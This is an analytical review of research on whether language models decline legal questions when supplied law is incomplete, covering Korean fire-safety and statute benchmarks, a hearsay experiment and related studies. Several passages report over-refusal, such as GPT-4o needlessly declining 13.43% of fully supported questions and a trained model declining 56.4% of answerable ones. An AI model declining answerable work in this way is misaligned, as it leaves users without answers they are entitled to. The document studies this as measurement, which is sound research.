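Findings outside law are also inconsistent. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared instruct and reasoning versions of models from six families. Their questions included school arithmetic problems with one necessary number removed, and a sample from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing.

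The reasoning versions were worse at declining to answer incomplete questions than at answering complete ones, while the instruct versions were generally better at declining. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this difference to reasoning training. As with Qwen3, though, part of it could arise because the reasoning versions answer complete questions better, not because they judge incomplete ones worse.

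Their analysis of the models' reasoning is closer to what Jung and colleagues describe. The models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. Sometimes they estimated the missing number, such as the typical number of students on a campus, and used the estimate in their calculations. The legal equivalent would be a model that notes that its prompt doesn't define an estate claim, assumes that retirement pay is one, and concludes that the supplied article is enough.

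Other results show no effect or the opposite one. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested whether models would leave code alone when asked to fix a bug that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly did nothing 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, a difference within the margin of error of about 7 points. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than changing the reasoning effort.

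*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. The researchers withheld part of the input, such as the text accompanying a film's poster, and recorded whether the model called the rest insufficient. Reasoning made models more likely to notice a gap, raising the share of inputs they called insufficient from 3.7% to 8.4%, but they still missed most gaps. Many of the reasoning runs hit the limit on output length, which makes the figures less reliable.

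*Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, 2025) found that reasoning models consistently outperformed general-purpose ones on Korean law. The benchmark supplies the court rulings that support each answer, so it resembles the sufficient condition, where Qwen3 Thinking and GPT-5 at low effort also improved. It does not test how models perform when the supplied law is incomplete.

### Putting Chinese legal text in front of the question

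To find out why reasoning might hurt, Jung and colleagues tried to make the models rely less on parametric knowledge, meaning what they learned in training. They cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that models do this when the prompt contains explicit knowledge. Jung and colleagues therefore put random passages from LexEval, a Chinese legal benchmark, before the Korean questions. The passages gave no direct clue to the answers. To control for the added length, the team also tried strings of random characters.

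With the Chinese text, GPT-5 at low effort improved on the partial questions by up to 4.4%, but at minimal effort it showed no meaningful change. If the 4.4% means percentage points, the gain is between four and five questions out of 107. The random strings made almost no difference.

Jung and colleagues infer that some of the original mistakes came from parametric knowledge. On this account, GPT-5 recalls the missing statute from training, treats it as if it were in the prompt, and answers that no more law is needed. Coherent legal text makes the model rely more on the prompt, so it detects the gap. Random strings contain no knowledge, so they don't have this effect. At minimal effort, GPT-5 presumably reasons too little to recall the statute.

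The account is plausible, and Jung and colleagues put it cautiously, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The reported gain of "up to" 4.4% is the largest they saw, and the largest of several results tends to overstate the true effect. The gain is also smaller than the fall from 0.717 to 0.651 that it is meant to explain, and that fall could be partly noise. And the Chinese passages contained no knowledge about the Korean question, so a finding about prompts containing useful knowledge may not apply to them.

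A competing explanation is that the Chinese text made GPT-5 reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that models reasoned much more briefly when passages from Shakespeare were placed before mathematics and science problems. On olympiad mathematics, the average reasoning length of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, fell from 24,180 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 11,876. The models worked towards an answer much as before, but once they had one they checked it less and stopped sooner.

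If reasoning lowers GPT-5's score on partial questions, shortening it should raise the score. A gain of 4.4 points would take GPT-5 at low effort from 0.651 to 0.695, two-thirds of the way back to its score at minimal effort. Shorter reasoning would also explain why the text had no effect at minimal effort, where there is little reasoning to shorten. Rodionov and colleagues found a similar contrast in Qwen3.5-27B, whose output shrank by 53% when it reasoned and by 19% when it answered directly.

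Shorter reasoning does not obviously explain why the random strings had no effect. Rodionov and colleagues used readable text in their main experiments and did not test GPT-5, so we can't tell whether random characters would have shortened its reasoning too.

Measuring the length of GPT-5's reasoning with and without the Chinese text would help decide between the explanations, as would measuring its accuracy on the sufficient questions. If the text only cuts reasoning short, that accuracy should fall from 0.973 towards the 0.885 that GPT-5 gets at minimal effort. If the text makes GPT-5 rely on the prompt instead of memory, accuracy should stay near 0.973, because the prompt contains all the necessary law.

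The most direct test of parametric knowledge would be to ask GPT-5, with no statutes in the prompt, what each missing provision says. If memory causes the errors, GPT-5 should wrongly accept incomplete law mostly where it can recite the missing provision. But memory also helps. In the retirement-pay question, the correct option gives only the heading of Article 473, and a model that remembers the article is more likely to choose it. Relying less on memory could therefore make GPT-5 better at noticing that a statute is missing but worse at picking the right one, and a single accuracy figure would combine the two effects.

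## Removing one link in a chain of fire-safety regulations

In the partial condition of CALRK-Bench, Jung and colleagues reward a model for naming the missing statute, and the model never answers the client's question. SearchFireSafety, which Chae and colleagues released in April 2026, gives the model the legal question itself and includes "cannot be determined" among the possible answers, so its results directly measure the unsupported-answer rate and the needless-decline rate. The final version of the paper, *Evaluating Structure-Aware Retrieval and Safety in Statute-Centric Legal QA* (2026), appeared that July at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

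The benchmark tests one particular kind of gap. A provision leaves a detail to another provision, and the researchers withhold the other one.

### How Korean law delegates details

Korean legislation has a fixed ranking. *Korean Legislation System*, a guide by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), puts the Constitution at the top, followed by acts, presidential decrees, ministry ordinances and finally the administrative rules that agencies issue. A lower text may not contradict the act above it. In fire safety, the levels below the Constitution divide the work roughly like this:

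| Level | Who makes it | Example from the fire-safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | New firefighting systems need an inspection within 60 days of the building's approval for use |
| Enforcement decree | President | What counts as a "windowless floor" |
| Enforcement rule | Ministry | How many fire extinguishers a vehicle must carry |
| Technical standard | Administrative agency | Whether a battery storage system needs its own water inlet |

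Besides delegating downwards, a provision can refer sideways, to a decree made under a different act.

The bottom level matters a great deal in practice. Chae and colleagues collected 876 questions that people had sent to the National Fire Agency through a government petition website, along with the agency's answers. Of these questions, 46.6% concerned installation methods and technical standards. The bottom level also matters outside fire safety. Asia Business Daily's *The Importance of Administrative Rules for Substantive Rule of Law* reports that there are about 19,000 administrative rules, some of which contain delegated matters that directly affect people's rights and duties.

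Applying a related standard instead of the applicable one can give the opposite answer. One petitioner asked whether a battery storage system could share a water inlet with the sprinklers. The agency replied that the standard for energy storage requires a separate inlet. A model that Chae and colleagues tested on the same question cited the sprinkler standard and concluded that sharing was allowed.

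Search programs often miss the lower text because it shares few words with the question. A petitioner's wording tends to match the general provision, while the answer is in a technical document that the general provision only cites. Chae and colleagues built a search method that follows these citations by giving extra weight to documents that the top results cite. With the better of their two search models, this raised the share of relevant provisions in the first ten results only slightly, from 53.8% to 54.7%. Also training that model on fire-safety questions raised the share to 58.4%. A language model that relies on such a search will often receive the provision that delegates a detail without the provision that supplies it.

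### Writing questions that need two documents

The researchers divided 131 laws and regulations in force on 30 April 2025 into 4,467 provisions, which they call documents. The government's legal website already links many provisions to those they cite. For references without a link, such as "the preceding Article", the researchers wrote a program that identified the provision.

They then picked pairs in which document A leaves a detail to document B, and gave both texts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o wrote a multiple-choice question for each pair, with the answer and an explanation. They told it to write a question that could be answered from A and B together but not from A alone, and not to cite laws or article numbers in the question.

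GPT-4o produced 5,091 questions, of which 3,395 passed the checks. The researchers discarded 562 for faulty formatting or for phrases such as "according to the text provided". They then checked whether each remaining question depended on both documents, and removed 1,076 that were answerable from document A alone and 58 that were unanswerable even with both.

Nearly a quarter of the well-formed questions failed the requirement the test depends on, even though GPT-4o's instructions stated it explicitly. If the researchers had kept these 1,076 questions, about 24% of the questions in the partial condition would have been answerable. A model that made no mistakes would have answered them, and the benchmark would have recorded an unsupported-answer rate of 24%. Anyone who automatically generates incomplete questions needs a similar check before the error rates mean much.

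The check probably missed some questions that could still be answered, since even in SQuAD 2.0, a few of the questions written by hand to be unanswerable had answers. The researchers are data scientists, and a fire-safety lawyer might see that document A is enough to answer a question they thought was unanswerable.

They also don't describe any check for questions that can be answered from document B alone. This doesn't matter in the partial condition, where the model sees only A, but it makes a high score with both documents weak evidence that a model can combine them.

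### The floor-area question

One petitioner asked whether the second floor of a building was a "windowless floor", a classification that can require the owner to install sprinklers and other equipment. The floor had an open-air corridor along one side, and its inner walls had no windows.

A decree under the fire-safety act defines a floor as windowless if its usable openings, such as windows large enough to climb through, have a total area of no more than one-thirtieth of the floor area. The petitioner asked whether to measure the floor area to the outer edge of the corridor or to the inner wall.

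Whether the corridor counts towards the floor area can decide whether the floor is windowless. Suppose the floor has 32 square metres of usable openings and measures 1,015 square metres with the corridor and 900 without it. The floor is windowless if the corridor counts, because the openings are smaller than one-thirtieth of the area (33.8 square metres), but not if the corridor is excluded, because one-thirtieth is then 30 square metres.

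The fire-safety decree does not explain how to measure floor area and instead refers to Article 119 of the decree under the Building Act, which defines it as the horizontal area enclosed by the centrelines of walls, columns or similar partitions. The National Fire Agency told the petitioner to use that method rather than measure from the inner wall surface.

Chae and colleagues give a multiple-choice question built on the same two provisions. It asks which definition of floor area to use when checking the one-thirtieth limit, and offers five options:

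1. the gross area within the building's outermost dimensions
2. the area enclosed by the centrelines of walls, columns or similar partitions
3. the usable interior, without walls, columns and service shafts
4. the total area of the rooms on the interior finish plan
5. cannot be answered with the given information

A model given both provisions should choose option 2. If the researchers withhold Article 119, the correct choice becomes option 5, although the question and options stay the same. As with the retirement-pay question, a model that chooses option 2 from memory gets the law right but earns no credit.

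This gap is easier to notice than the one in the desk example, because the fire-safety definition cites the missing article, whereas Regulation 29 gives the shopper a right to cancel without mentioning made-to-measure goods. The same should hold across the benchmark, because the researchers chose pairs in which document A refers to document B. SearchFireSafety therefore tests whether a model notices a gap that the supplied text points to. It does not test for exceptions that the supplied rule never mentions, and models would probably do worse on those.

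### A formal condition for safety

Chae and colleagues define safety as declining when the chain of delegation is broken. A safe model must satisfy:

P(decline | q, C_part) > P(ŷ | q, C_part)

Here q is the question, C_part is the supplied context after the researchers remove the document that completes the chain, and ŷ is a specific answer that the remaining text does not support. The model must be more likely to decline than to give that answer.

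A model can meet this condition and still give unsupported answers more often than it declines. Suppose it has a 40% chance of declining and a 30% chance of choosing each of two wrong options. Declining is more likely than either wrong option, so the condition holds, but if the model sampled its response from those probabilities, it would give an unsupported answer 60% of the time. It would decline every time if it always gave its most likely response.

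A model that declines everything also satisfies the condition, which places no demand on how it behaves when the law is complete. For that reason the researchers also ran the questions with both documents. They did not compare probabilities in the experiments. They counted which option each model chose, under three settings:

- With no context, the model sees only the question and options, which shows how much it can do from parametric knowledge and guesswork.
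- With full context, it sees documents A and B. This is a sufficient condition.
- With partial context, it sees only document A.

The prompt for the full and partial settings told models to rely solely on the supplied documents. It also told them to select the "cannot be determined" option if the documents did not contain the answer. The no-context prompt had no such instruction. In all three settings, models could reply only with an option's number.

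### How five models did

Chae and colleagues tested GPT-4o and four open-weight models: LG's Exaone 3.5, Naver's HyperClovaX, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Model | No context: right / declined / wrong | Full context: right / declined / wrong | Partial context: declined (right) / answered (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.38 / 15.99 / 25.63 | 81.72 / 8.13 / 10.15 | 52.31 / 47.69 |
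| HyperClovaX 14B | 65.13 / 4.39 / 30.48 | 84.47 / 5.33 / 10.20 | 42.97 / 57.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.32 / 6.80 / 36.88 | 79.46 / 5.66 / 14.88 | 51.34 / 48.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.54 / 12.96 / 26.50 | 86.06 / 4.45 / 9.49 | 54.38 / 45.62 |
| GPT-4o | 66.60 / 14.90 / 18.50 | 85.24 / 13.43 / 1.33 | 72.10 / 27.90 |

The four open models answered between 46% and 57% of the questions they should have declined, even though they were given an explicit instruction, a ready-made option for declining and a text that cites the missing one. Accuracy with full context would not have predicted this, since HyperClovaX came within a point of GPT-4o on that measure but gave an unsupported answer about twice as often when document B was missing.

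Chae and colleagues call these answers hallucinations, but many of them may be correct statements of law. With no documents, the models chose the right option 56% to 67% of the time. GPT-4o was right on 78% of the questions it answered in that setting. If it was equally accurate in the partial setting, about 22 of its 27.90 percentage points of unsupported answers matched the withheld provision.

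Models' recall of Korean fire-safety law is unreliable. Korea replaced its fire-safety code with two new ones in 2022, and Chae and colleagues report that GPT-4o and other leading models trained on older text often state obsolete standards. Still, it would help to know how many of the answers given with partial context were right, since a model that correctly recalls a provision needs a different remedy from one that invents a rule.

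The benchmark has no insufficient condition, so it can't show whether supplying half of the required law is more misleading than supplying none. Evidence from outside law suggests that partial information can be more misleading. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that contain nothing about the answer with pages that give only its general category, such as a type of pneumonia when the question asks for the specific disease. Models declined to answer more often with either kind of page than with no page, but the increase was 28.5 percentage points when the page had nothing about the answer and only 14.7 when it gave the category. In one model, both kinds of page produced about the same increase.

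### The trade between the two errors

GPT-4o gives fewer unsupported answers than Qwen3-32B but declines needlessly more often. When a document is missing, GPT-4o still answers 27.90% of the time, compared with 45.62% for Qwen3-32B. When everything is supplied, GPT-4o declines 13.43% of the time, compared with 4.45% for Qwen3-32B.

Chae and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's needless declines to excessive caution that sometimes suppresses valid reasoning. Yet with full context the two models gave almost the same share of right answers, 85.24% and 86.06%. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o mostly declined to answer, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered wrongly. GPT-4o may therefore have been declining many questions that it would otherwise have got wrong, in which case its caution deprived users of very few right answers. Making GPT-4o choose a substantive answer to each question it declined would test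 this.

Each of the other three models gave more unsupported answers and more needless declines than Qwen3-32B, so there was no such trade-off. They were worse at telling complete law from incomplete law.

Whether GPT-4o is better at this than Qwen3-32B depends on the measure. GPT-4o declined 59 percentage points more often when a document was missing than when both were present, and Qwen3-32B declined 50 points more often, which favours GPT-4o. But a simple subtraction is affected by how readily a model declines in general. Psychologists deal with this problem using a measure called d′ (d-prime):

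d′ = z(decline rate with partial context) − z(decline rate with full context)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. The measure assumes that a model has an internal signal of how incomplete the law looks, and declines whenever the signal passes a threshold. It estimates how far apart the signals for complete and incomplete law are, regardless of the threshold. GPT-4o scores about 1.7 and Qwen3-32B about 1.8. Their error rates could therefore differ mostly because GPT-4o has a lower threshold for declining.

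Training a model to decline can have the same effect as lowering its threshold for declining. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a non-legal benchmark, compared models before and after such training. After training, one small model, Trust-Align 3B, correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but it also needlessly declined 56.4% of answerable ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted hardly changed.

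### What extra legal training did

Developers often adapt a general model to a profession by training it further on that profession's documents. Chae and colleagues did this by training both Qwen3 models to predict the next word in legal text, a method called continued pretraining.

Both models became more accurate with no context and with full context. With partial context, both declined to answer less often than before, when the rates were 51.34% for Qwen3-8B and 54.38% for Qwen3-32B. Chae and colleagues call the drop marked but do not give its size in the text. Someone choosing a model for legal work by its accuracy on complete questions would pick the adapted version, and would get more unsupported answers when the search step missed a document.

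Chae and colleagues suggest that the training made the models more fluent in law and more ready to commit to an answer, but less able to judge their own uncertainty. There are at least two other explanations:

- The models may have learned more law. If the training text included the withheld provisions, the models could recall them and answer from memory, and more of their unsupported answers would then be correct.
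- The training may have weakened an earlier habit of following instructions. Legal text gives a model plenty of practice at continuing a legal passage and none at replying that a passage is incomplete.

*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) makes the related point that a model trained only to answer questions with sufficient context gets no signal about when to decline. Chae and colleagues used a different kind of training, but it also doesn't teach a model when to decline.

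If extra knowledge is the explanation, a larger share of partial-context answers should match the withheld provision. If the explanation is a loss of instruction-following, that loss should also appear after the same amount of training on non-legal text, which would be a useful control. It would also help to know how often the adapted models declined with full context. If that rate fell too, the training may have raised the threshold for declining without making the models worse at spotting gaps, and some of the gain in full-context accuracy would come from questions they used to decline.

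The finding comes from two models in one family. The researchers trained them differently, adjusting far more of the 8B model than of the 32B one. Both changed in the same direction, which is some evidence that the effect does not depend on one training set-up, but the finding needs repeating with other models and other legal text before anyone treats it as a general drawback of legal training.

### How far the results apply

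The instruction to decline is probably the biggest difference between this test and ordinary use. People who paste a regulation into a chatbot and ask about their building seldom tell the model to decline if the text is incomplete, and never give it a numbered option for declining. The results therefore apply best to legal research tools whose developers have put an instruction to decline in every prompt.

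Such instructions can greatly affect how often models decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that a carefully written system prompt made models decline more often, though not reliably. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) controlled how often models declined just by changing how strongly the prompt encouraged it and how many of its worked examples ended in a decline. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When tested without the instruction, the model did not correctly decline any unanswerable questions.

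In SearchFireSafety, the models declined 4% to 16% of questions with no context and 43% to 72% with partial context. The partial setting added both a document and an instruction, so the results can't show how much of the increase came from the instruction. Running the partial-context questions again without the instruction would separate the two effects, and would probably give a higher rate of unsupported answers.

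GPT-4o's results need extra caution because it also wrote the questions. The benchmark counts an answer as right if it matches the one GPT-4o gave when writing the question, so GPT-4o is marked right when it repeats its own misreading. This may partly explain why only 1.33% of its full-context answers were wrong, while every other model got at least 9% wrong. Its score with partial context may benefit too, since each question reflects GPT-4o's own view of what document A leaves open. Even so, it answered 28% of the questions it had written to be unanswerable. Comparisons among the other four models avoid this problem, and a second set of questions by a different author would show how much it affects GPT-4o's scores.

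All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so their exact rates are a poor guide to the models people use now. The bias towards answering may well remain, as it did in the newer open models Zhang and colleagues tested on non-legal questions. With 3,395 questions, chance would move a model's rate by less than two percentage points either way, or somewhat more if many questions share the same provisions. The rates are therefore much more precise than any based on CALRK-Bench's 22 consultations.

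The synthetic questions also seem much easier than the ones people ask. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o write full answers to the petition questions, and graded them against the fire agency's replies. With no documents, it got 24.50% right, compared with 66.60% on the multiple-choice questions. With all the relevant documents, it got 58.97%, compared with 85.24%. The grader was again GPT-4o, which was stricter than human graders, but not by enough to explain the difference. Multiple-choice options make questions much easier for a model, and a question written from two provisions will fit those provisions better than a petitioner's question.

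The researchers did not use the petition questions to test declining, and some of the questions would not have suited a test where a model either picks an answer or declines. For example, one petitioner asked whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp might be exempt as a place where outside air flows through, and that the petitioner should settle the details with the local fire station.

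## Supplying a statute without the court rulings that limit it

In SearchFireSafety, the supplied provision cites the missing document, but a statute does not cite later court rulings that limit it. If a search tool finds only the statute, the text it gives the model therefore looks complete.

In *Judgement Day*, a talk at Open Source Summit India, Murugapandian (2026) reports an experiment in which three leading models of 2025 answered legal questions less accurately when given the relevant statute without the controlling ruling than when given no law. He calls this "statutory myopia", meaning that the model relies on the retrieved text over its existing knowledge of rules that conflict with or override it.

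### A statement that one rule admits and another bars

His main example concerns hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers at trial to prove what it asserts. American courts generally exclude hearsay because, as EBSCO explains, the opposing side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. The Federal Rules of Evidence allow exceptions, many for statements that are likely to be reliable. One exception in Rule 803 covers "excited utterances", which people make about a startling event while still under the stress of it.

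Suppose a man is on trial for hitting a woman with a bottle. A neighbour saw the attack and, still shaking, described it to a police officer who arrived after the attacker had gone. She does not come to the trial, so the prosecutor asks the officer to repeat her words. They are hearsay, but Rule 803 would let the jury hear them.

The Constitution, which overrides the Federal Rules, would not let the jury hear the neighbour's account. The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this right bars "testimonial" statements by an absent witness unless the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose is to create evidence. The neighbour's account qualifies because the danger had passed and the officer was establishing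 what had happened.

A model with only Rule 803 in its prompt might well conclude that the jury can hear the neighbour's statement. Even adding Crawford might not make the prompt sufficient. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that a call to the emergency services describing an ongoing emergency is not testimonial, so the jury could hear the same words if the neighbour had said them to an operator during the attack.

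### The experiment and its results

Murugapandian took 239 questions from three LegalBench tasks. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each one with and without supplied law, under each of three instructions about how to interpret law, for a total of 4,302 trials.

His blog post *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* (2026) describes how he withheld the rulings. He put federal rules, constitutional amendments and major Supreme Court cases into a searchable database. For each question, a program retrieved the best-matching passages but skipped any source on a blacklist. For hearsay questions, it could retrieve Rules 801 to 803 but not *Crawford*.

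| Task | Questions | What the model decides | Accuracy with no law, then with incomplete law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 94 | Whether evidence is hearsay | 77%, then 56% |
| Abercrombie | 95 | Which of five categories of distinctiveness a trademark belongs to | No change |
| Personal jurisdiction | 50 | Whether a court has authority over a defendant | 2 points lower |

Overall accuracy fell from 87% to 78%. GPT-5 fell from 86% to 78%, DeepSeek R1 from 85% to 76%, and Gemini from 81% to 75%. The overall 87% cannot be the models' average because it is higher than any single model's score. Murugapandian's summary of the study, *Reasoning Over Recall* (2026), calls it "ensemble" accuracy, which probably means the three models voted on each answer. The average of their individual scores fell slightly less, from 84% to about 76%.

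Hearsay accounts for about 95% of the overall fall in accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each task. The slides from the talk show no change on trademarks, although the summary says that accuracy fell on all three tasks. The 2-point fall on personal jurisdiction amounts to one question in 50.

Murugapandian ran no statistical tests, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the hearsay result. If we count one answer per question, a fall of 21 points is about 20 questions out of 94. Even in the weakest case, with 42 answers going from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.

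### Strict reading and wider principles

The three instructions are based on schools of judicial thought. The "textualist" prompt told models to "interpret strictly by ordinary meaning" and ignore consequences. The "purposivist" prompt told them to advance the law's broader purpose. The "legal realist" prompt told them to put fairness, public policy and real-world impact above rigid rules.

Incomplete law lowered scores most under the textualist prompt, where DeepSeek R1's score fell by 12.1 points, and least under the realist prompt, where Gemini's fell by 3.8. Scores fell by between 5.9 and 7.9 points under the purposivist prompt. Murugapandian concludes that a model told to prioritise explicit text relies more on whatever text it has.

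The gap between 12.1 and 3.8 overstates the effect of the prompt, because the two figures come from different models and Gemini lost less in general. If each model's reported fall is its average over the three prompts, DeepSeek R1 must have lost roughly 7 to 9 points under the realist prompt, so changing the prompt made a difference of about 3 to 5 points for that model. The textualist prompt also did not tell models to ignore other law, and a textualist judge still applies the Constitution.

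### Why Crawford cannot explain the hearsay result

The bigger problem is that none of the hearsay answers depends on Crawford. According to *hearsay*, the task's documentation from the Stanford group Hazy Research, the task tests only whether evidence meets the definition of hearsay and deliberately excludes the exceptions. The neighbour's statement would count as hearsay whether or not the jury could hear it, so neither Rule 803 nor Crawford would change the correct answer. In three of the task's five question types, the evidence is not hearsay, for example because the witness made the statement in court.

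The definition is in Rule 801, which the search program could retrieve. Whenever it did, the prompt contained the law needed to answer and therefore belonged to the sufficient condition.

The models may have lost marks by answering whether the hearsay rule excludes the evidence instead of whether the evidence is hearsay. Murugapandian describes the task as deciding whether evidence is admissible. A model that had just read Rule 803 might answer "no" for an excited utterance, meaning that the hearsay rule does not exclude it, when the expected answer was "yes, it is hearsay".

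Rule 801 could also have lowered the models' scores, because its definition of hearsay is narrower than the one used for the labels. For instance, it does not count a party's own words as hearsay when the opposing side uses them against that party. In one of Hazy Research's examples, the issue is whether Alex is a soccer fan, and the evidence is that he told his brother "I like soccer". The documentation treats this as hearsay, but Rule 801 does not if Alex is a party and his opponent offers the evidence.

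Murugapandian read 25 of the wrong hearsay answers. In 60% of them, he judged the retrieved text relevant but misleading without the ruling that overrides it. In the other 40%, he judged it not relevant enough, so by his own count ten of the 25 errors do not fit the Crawford explanation. He also acknowledges that he inferred, but did not verify, that the models had learned the relevant case law.

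It would help to break down the 21-point fall by the five types of question and to search the models' existing written reasoning for Crawford. The proposed explanation requires the models to have used Crawford when they were given no law.

### What the design can measure

Each reply had to contain an explanation and a verdict chosen from the task's labels, none of which meant "cannot be determined". Because the models could not decline to give a verdict, the experiment cannot show whether they would have recognised that law was missing. It was designed to measure how much harm incomplete law does when nobody notices the omission.

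The experiment also never supplied the statute and the ruling together, so we cannot tell whether adding the ruling would have restored the lost accuracy, or whether any legal text in the prompt would have made the models do worse.

### Does supplied text displace knowledge, or does knowledge fill the gap?

Murugapandian attributes this result to supplied text displacing what a model learned in training. A model recalls both the rule and its override when the prompt contains no law, but if the prompt includes the rule, it focuses on that text and neglects the override.

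Jung and colleagues suspected the opposite cause for GPT-5's errors on CALRK-Bench. They thought the model might have recalled a missing statute and treated it as if it were in the prompt. Under either explanation, a model answers when it should decline. Displacement turns right answers into wrong ones, while a model that fills the gap from its own knowledge stays about as accurate as it was with no law supplied.

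Two of Murugapandian's three tasks fit the second explanation better. The five trademark categories come from a 1976 appeals court ruling, and the "minimum contacts" test for personal jurisdiction comes from a 1945 Supreme Court ruling. A statute alone would not supply either, yet accuracy hardly changed, so the models must have relied on memory or on the task description in the prompt. Murugapandian says that the trademark task has no override to miss, and that the jurisdiction test is too well known for retrieved text to suppress. But Crawford is also well known, so testing this explanation would require a separate measure of how well each model remembers each ruling.

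There seems to be no published replication, but other studies from 2026 bear on the question. The clearest support for displacement comes from *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (Cengiz, 2026), in which a small Google model answered 300 Polish legal examination questions and named the provision behind each answer. It named the right provision 47.0% of the time with no supplied law, but only 37.7% with randomly chosen articles from the right act. On 46 questions it named the right provision only without the articles, and on 18 only with them.

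Cengiz concludes that plausible but wrong provisions displace correct knowledge. However, randomly chosen articles lowered the figure even further, to 25.3%, so plausibility cannot be the main cause. The model may have assumed that it should cite something from the prompt.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) altered details in EU legal documents, such as dates and exceptions, and found that models similarly deferred to the supplied text. The prompt allowed models to discount text that seemed incomplete or misleading, but they still relied on false information that contradicted what they had learned in training, and larger models were more likely to do so. The altered documents were false, though, whereas a statute supplied without the ruling that limits it is accurate but incomplete.

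The best contrary evidence comes from *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small models on 150 multiple-choice questions about Bangladeshi law. The prompt had three versions: one with no law, one with five sections of the relevant act, including the section that governs the question, and one with the governing section replaced by another from the same act. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose correctly under all four orderings of the options.

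| Model | No law | Five sections, governing one missing | Five sections, governing one included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7% | 24.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 38.7% | 49.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.7% | 58.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57.3% | 64.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 70.0% | 69.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.7% | 79.3% | 94.0% |

Four of the six models did better with incomplete law than with none, and Gemma barely changed. Small models may have less knowledge for the supplied text to displace, and the other sections may have contained useful hints. There is also no reason to expect those sections to point to a wrong answer, whereas Rule 803 points clearly to the wrong answer about the neighbour's statement. Supplied text may displace a model's knowledge mostly when it suggests a different answer.

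Missing law also did little harm in *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), where seven models wrote full legal opinions on 81 German examination cases. The search methods missed between 76% and 96% of the provisions cited in the cases' model solutions. Even so, scores ranged from 2.5 points lower to 4.1 points higher, out of 100, than when no law was supplied. The prompt warned that the selection was incomplete and that a provision might apply even if it was absent. This warning may have limited the harm, and running the same prompts without it would show how much.

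### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would use cases whose outcome turns on an override, such as the neighbour's statement to the officer. Each would have a near-identical partner in which the override does not apply, such as her call during the attack, so that a model could not score well by always giving the same answer. Researchers would first ask each model what the ruling holds, with no law supplied, to find out which rulings it knows. For those rulings, the two explanations predict different results:

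| Law in the prompt | If supplied text displaces knowledge | If knowledge fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right |
| Statute only | Often wrong | Right |
| Statute and the name of the ruling | Mostly right again | Right |
| Statute and the full ruling | Right | Right |
| Unrelated legal text of the same length | Right | Right |

If the unrelated text also lowered accuracy, the likely cause would be distraction. When a model does not know a ruling, both explanations predict mistakes when it is given only the statute, so including those cases would only make the comparison less clear.

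Repeating the test with an option to decline would also measure whether the model recognises that the supplied law is insufficient. A model that draws on its knowledge of Crawford when given Rule 803 can detect that the prompt omits the ruling. If the supplied text stops the model from using that knowledge, it has no basis for declining.

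## Offering "none of these" when the right court ruling is missing

In Murugapandian's experiment, models had to give a verdict even when the prompt lacked the controlling ruling. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) lets them decline. Demir took CaseHOLD, an existing test of American case law, removed the right ruling from about a third of the questions, and added a "none of these" option.

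The test imitates a mistake that courts now see often. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about errors that AI introduced into legal documents. On 19 October 2026, according to Demir, it listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from that year. Ten months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712. The best-known errors are invented cases, but in 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support, which checking that the case exists would not catch. The database cannot show how common these errors are, because it covers only those that a court noticed and wrote about. It also includes some decisions where a party alleged AI use but it was not confirmed.

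### Hiding the right holding

A holding is the legal rule a court applies to the facts of a case to decide it. Lawyers can rely on it in later cases, and American judges often summarise it in brackets after a citation, starting with the word "holding". Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, used these summaries to build CaseHOLD, a set of more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives a passage from a court opinion with the bracketed summary blanked out, followed by five holdings. One is the summary the judge wrote, and the other four come from other citations. A law student who took the test got 94% right.

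A program chooses the holdings used as wrong answers by comparing their wording with that of the correct holding. Its similarity measure, TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare words, so sharing "suppression" counts for more than sharing "plaintiff". The program takes the most similar holdings but skips any that score above 0.75 out of 1, since a near-copy might also be correct.

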